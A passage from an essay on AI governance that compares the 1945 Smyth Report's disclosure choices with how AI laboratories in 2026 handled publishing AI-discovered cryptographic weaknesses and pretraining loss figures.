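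The available estimates of how much time the Soviets saved all concern spying, not the Smyth Report. Holloway wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Assadi calls this a subjective guess, though a believable one from the historian who had studied the project most thoroughly. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. Gordin thinks it is an open question whether spying saved any time, because the Soviets checked what they received so laboriously, but he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Assadi replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one.

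One of these estimates does bear indirectly on the report. Ord takes his upper figure from the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on the Soviets learning of the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than August 1945, the month Smyth described it in print. Rhodes therefore seems to assume that, without spies, the Soviets would have learned of it from what the Americans published. On that reasoning, the report mattered little because spies had already revealed the route, but would otherwise have mattered a good deal.

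Even if the report saved research time, it may not have brought the test forward by as much, because the project also lacked uranium. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get it. Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov later estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany only in 1946. Kurchatov's original target for the bomb was 1947, and he missed it by two years despite having both the report and the stolen design.

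### Other countries

Countries with few or no spies in the Manhattan Project had more to learn from the report. Ord believes it "would have greatly helped many other programmes", which fits Goldschmidt's remark about newcomers. The report eventually appeared in more than 40 languages.

The later spread of nuclear weapons is poor evidence of how much the report helped other countries. Britain exploded its first bomb in 1952, but British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and needed Smyth's account less than most. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. Those dates depended on when each government decided to build a bomb and on the money, uranium and outside help it could get, so the long delays do not show that the report was useless.

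Later bomb projects count against the idea that an outline makes a bomb easy to build. Gordin observes that no country has yet built one in less time than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, even though later countries knew it could be done and could read how the Americans had done it. A simpler explanation may be that few of them were willing to spend as much as the United States had in wartime. The best evidence that the report helped newcomers is still Goldschmidt's testimony, but he did not estimate how many years it saved.

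## Whether the report is a good model for AI laboratories

Writers on AI often look to the Manhattan Project for lessons, but few seem to have used the Smyth Report as a guide to what laboratories should publish. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats the report mainly as background to Soviet spying, and the lessons Assadi draws for AI also concern spying. One lesson, that the value of leaked information depends on what is holding a rival back, also applies to publication. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing methods will produce transformative AI once companies make the systems large enough. If that is true, a rival gains little from learning about algorithms because it still needs the computers. But if the leader's advantage lies in a few simple ideas, a rival who learns them can catch up quickly. Assadi adds that part of the advantage may be tacit knowledge, such as a sense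 of which research directions are promising, which is hard to pass on.

Ord draws broader lessons from the bomb's development but is careful about how far they apply. He recommends treating the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". He points out that the new technologies are not weapons and that the competitors may be companies instead of nations at war.

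*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews how biologists, cybersecurity researchers and the nuclear field handle dangerous information. It recommends that AI laboratories set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and laboratories would store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps would presumably let researchers prove later that they had been first, which would ease Groves's worry about scientists who felt cheated of credit. Wasil and colleagues also point out that a laboratory can release a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one, which is a reason to wait when the risks are uncertain.

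Others doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI at all. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites two experts who wrote that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general-purpose capability that others can use and improve. Readers of the Smyth Report still had to build factories before they could make a bomb, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model can use it the same day. The report is therefore a precedent at most for publishing research findings, and laboratories need another guide for releasing models.

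The case for following it even that far has to be reconstructed from the arguments of 1945. It rests on four premises:

- An official account prevents worse leaks.
- The discloser can separate what the public needs from what helps a rival.
- The discloser can judge what rivals already know or could soon find.
- The discloser has the authority and the motive to draw the line for the public's benefit.

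### Preventing worse leaks

AI companies and the US government recently faced a problem similar to the one that worried Stimson. In late November 2026 people speculated that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged that encryption upgrades be sped up immediately. The same day, it and other agencies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was.

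On 5 December, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The White House circulated the statement, along with one from the Director of National Intelligence.

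The companies' purpose was close to Stimson's, but they spoke only after a week of speculation, while Groves had his account ready before the first bomb fell. They also published a few paragraphs instead of a book, which leaves reporters and rival researchers much to look for. In their defence, Groves had found at Hanford that even a very limited official story could satisfy the press.

An official account does much less to stop spies. The Smyth Report was meant for reporters and talkative workers, and by the time it appeared, Fuchs and Hall had already given Moscow what the report left out. Assadi expects some future AI spies to act from nationalism or a belief that research should be open, and others for money, since penalties for spying are lower in the private sector. An official account would not remove any of these motives, though at best it would help well-meaning employees know what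 they can discuss.

### Separating what the public needs from what helps a rival

In some ways the cryptographic weaknesses are easier to handle than the bomb was. People who run computer systems mainly need to know that they should move to newer encryption standards soon, and they can do that without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Smyth's readers were supposed to judge national policy, and it was much harder to say how much physics they needed for that.

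Even so, a rival can learn from the announcement alone that weaknesses exist, that they lie in the mathematics and not in faulty software, and that AI models can help find them. Two laboratories succeeded separately, so the discovery was probably not just luck. The newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses, which suggests that a rival should look at the older methods they are meant to replace. The companies also moved their own migration forward from several years out to the first half of 2027, a sign of how seriously they take the problem.

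Smyth thought Hiroshima had given the world this kind of information. A mathematician who has looked for such an attack and failed now has a reason to keep looking. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have recognized part of the danger, because they also withheld the exact timelines of their discoveries, which a rival could have used to estimate the effort required.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a version of the widely used AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use. The July and December decisions suggest a rule: describe an attack unless people depend on its target. This rule is easier to apply than the criteria of 1945, because a company can more reliably find out whether people use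 an algorithm than guess what foreign scientists know.

Withholding information prevents independent experts from checking the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that encryption owes much of its strength to open research and hostile scrutiny. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser has great expertise in the field, but also a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

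Her argument implies that this kind of secrecy should be temporary. Once everyone has moved to the new standards, the details will be of little use to an attacker, except for reading old recorded messages. The officials of 1945 had no such remedy to wait for, because a design for an implosion bomb would be dangerous for as long as anyone could obtain plutonium.

The other recent case concerns AI research itself. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors as "loss". Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale, and lower figures are better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and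 monitor AI behaviour well enough.

The main graph plots loss against date. It does not show how much computing power or data each model needed, or which design changes produced the improvement, so nobody could train a model from it. In the terms of 1945, it is almost entirely overview information.

Outsiders still learned a good deal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come mostly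 from later stages of training. A large improvement began with GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model was better still.

A competitor deciding how to divide its budget can conclude that pretraining is worth the money again. Szilard complained that the Smyth Report gave rivals similar guidance about which approach to pursue. Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

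The public got something in return, since METR could analyse the figures itself. But the figures are a weak basis for common limits. Mowshowitz explains that differences in training data and in how models divide text into units make scores hard to compare between companies. OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

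Wasil and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could share some findings only with safety researchers or other trusted outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed reporting tiers for safety evaluations of AI models in biology. Such tiers could improve on the 1945 rules, which offered only a choice between printing a fact and withholding it. Anything Smyth printed for an American voter also reached Soviet engineers. With tiers, a company could tell the public how a model performed but show the test questions only to people it had vetted, since the questions might point to the hard steps in making a weapon. But tiers work only if the vetted people keep the information to themselves, and several spies passed the Manhattan Project's vetting.

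### Judging what rivals could find

Competitors may have learned less from OpenAI's figures than it seems. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argued that public information largely explains the sudden improvement. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Smyth's reviewers also relied on the argument that outsiders could deduce what was published, and it has the same weakness here, because the commenter worked out the explanation after seeing the graph. When OpenAI published the graph, the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed that one of the closed laboratories had "finally" provided evidence on whether pretraining was plateauing, so at least one well-informed outsider had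 not considered the question settled.

The history of the bomb shows that people can badly misjudge how obvious an idea is. As Ord recounts, the American programme did not realise for two years that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons, and learned it from the British. An American judging from this would have thought the idea hard to find, yet Soviet physicists worked it out for themselves. An idea can also become easy to find very suddenly. Only two people thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before news of fission spread in January 1939. After that, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week.

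The independent-discovery test was meant to turn such guesses into a standard. A fact passed if 15 scientists could find it within a year in a college laboratory. Suppose AI agents can do that much skilled research in a week at little cost. Many more findings would then pass, and in one respect they should, because publishing a result that any competitor can reproduce in a week saves a competitor only that week.

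But the answer now depends on whose agents do the work. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that nobody else can use, and are adding safeguards to keep their commercial models from helping with new attacks. A foreign laboratory with equally strong models might find the same weaknesses soon, while a criminal group might not find them for years. In 1945, a college laboratory was a rough standard for any rival, but there is no obvious equivalent today.

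The test also leaves out how much harm a single fact can do. Two laboratories found the weaknesses separately in recent months, so the findings might well pass the test, but it would be absurd to conclude that the companies should publish the attacks. The officials of 1945 could tolerate this gap because no single fact from nuclear physics could hurt anybody without a huge industrial effort. A working attack on encryption could do harm as soon as someone received it. Ease of discovery is a reason to warn defenders quickly, but it does not make the details of such an attack safe to publish.

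Capable agents would also make it less safe to publish an overview while withholding the details. Because a rival still needed years to learn how to make the barriers, Smyth could safely write that gaseous diffusion worked. If agents can fill in the missing steps, telling a rival which approach works reveals much more. This danger is greater in software and mathematics than in industrial chemistry, where someone still has to build the plant. In AI research, the nearest equivalent is the computing power needed for experiments, which returns us to Assadi's question about what is holding rivals back.

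Tolman could only estimate what 15 scientists might do, but an AI laboratory could run a test. It could give a publicly available model the published literature and a fixed budget, then see whether the model reaches the finding the laboratory is considering withholding. If it did, withholding the finding would probably gain little time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a rival might have better models or ask better questions. The laboratory would have to avoid hinting at the answer in its instructions and repeat the test as models improved.

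### Authority and motive

Groves could decide what every worker on the project was allowed to say and threaten them with prosecution if they disobeyed. An AI company can discipline its own staff, but it has no power over its competitors. If several laboratories make the same discovery, the one least worried about publishing can release it even if the others want to keep it secret.

The situation before the Manhattan Project is a closer match. In early 1939 Szilard tried to persuade Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about the chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published in March and again in April. Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second article, and that by then there was no way to contain the news. Szilard may have been right about the danger, but he had no power to stop others from publishing.

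Competition also gives companies mixed motives. Wasil and colleagues note that publishing research can attract investors and talented staff. They also cite a 2023 statement in which Anthropic said it rarely published work on AI capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. OpenAI's loss figures supported a safety proposal, but they also advertised an unreleased model that was better than anything the company sold. Readers cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

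The figures soon prompted Anthropic to release its own. Mowshowitz called on the company to do so, and its chief science officer published them on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data and described the decision as responding in kind. The new graphs included three unreleased models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed at almost the same time that people tend to overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models, and that most of those released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

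Groves wanted his account to end discussion of the subject, but Pachocki wanted others to join in, so this exchange was partly a success. McCandlish's remark may still have been the part most useful to a rival. If strong models need less computing power than outsiders assumed, more of the leaders' advantage must lie in their methods and data. By Assadi's reasoning, ideas are then more valuable to steal, and the leaders lose more by publishing them.

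Like these companies, the government in 1945 had its own interests, since Stimson and Groves published the report largely to control what others said. The two cases differ more in who answered for the decision, which in 1945 was the president. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. In AI, she writes, those individuals include company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

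The cryptography announcement came closer to the arrangement of 1945. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". That gave the decision more public authority than either company had alone, though they did not explain who would have prevailed in a disagreement. The government is also not a neutral judge of such findings, since its intelligence agencies break foreign codes as well as protect American ones. The companies acknowledged in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", which also limits the government's influence over what companies publish.
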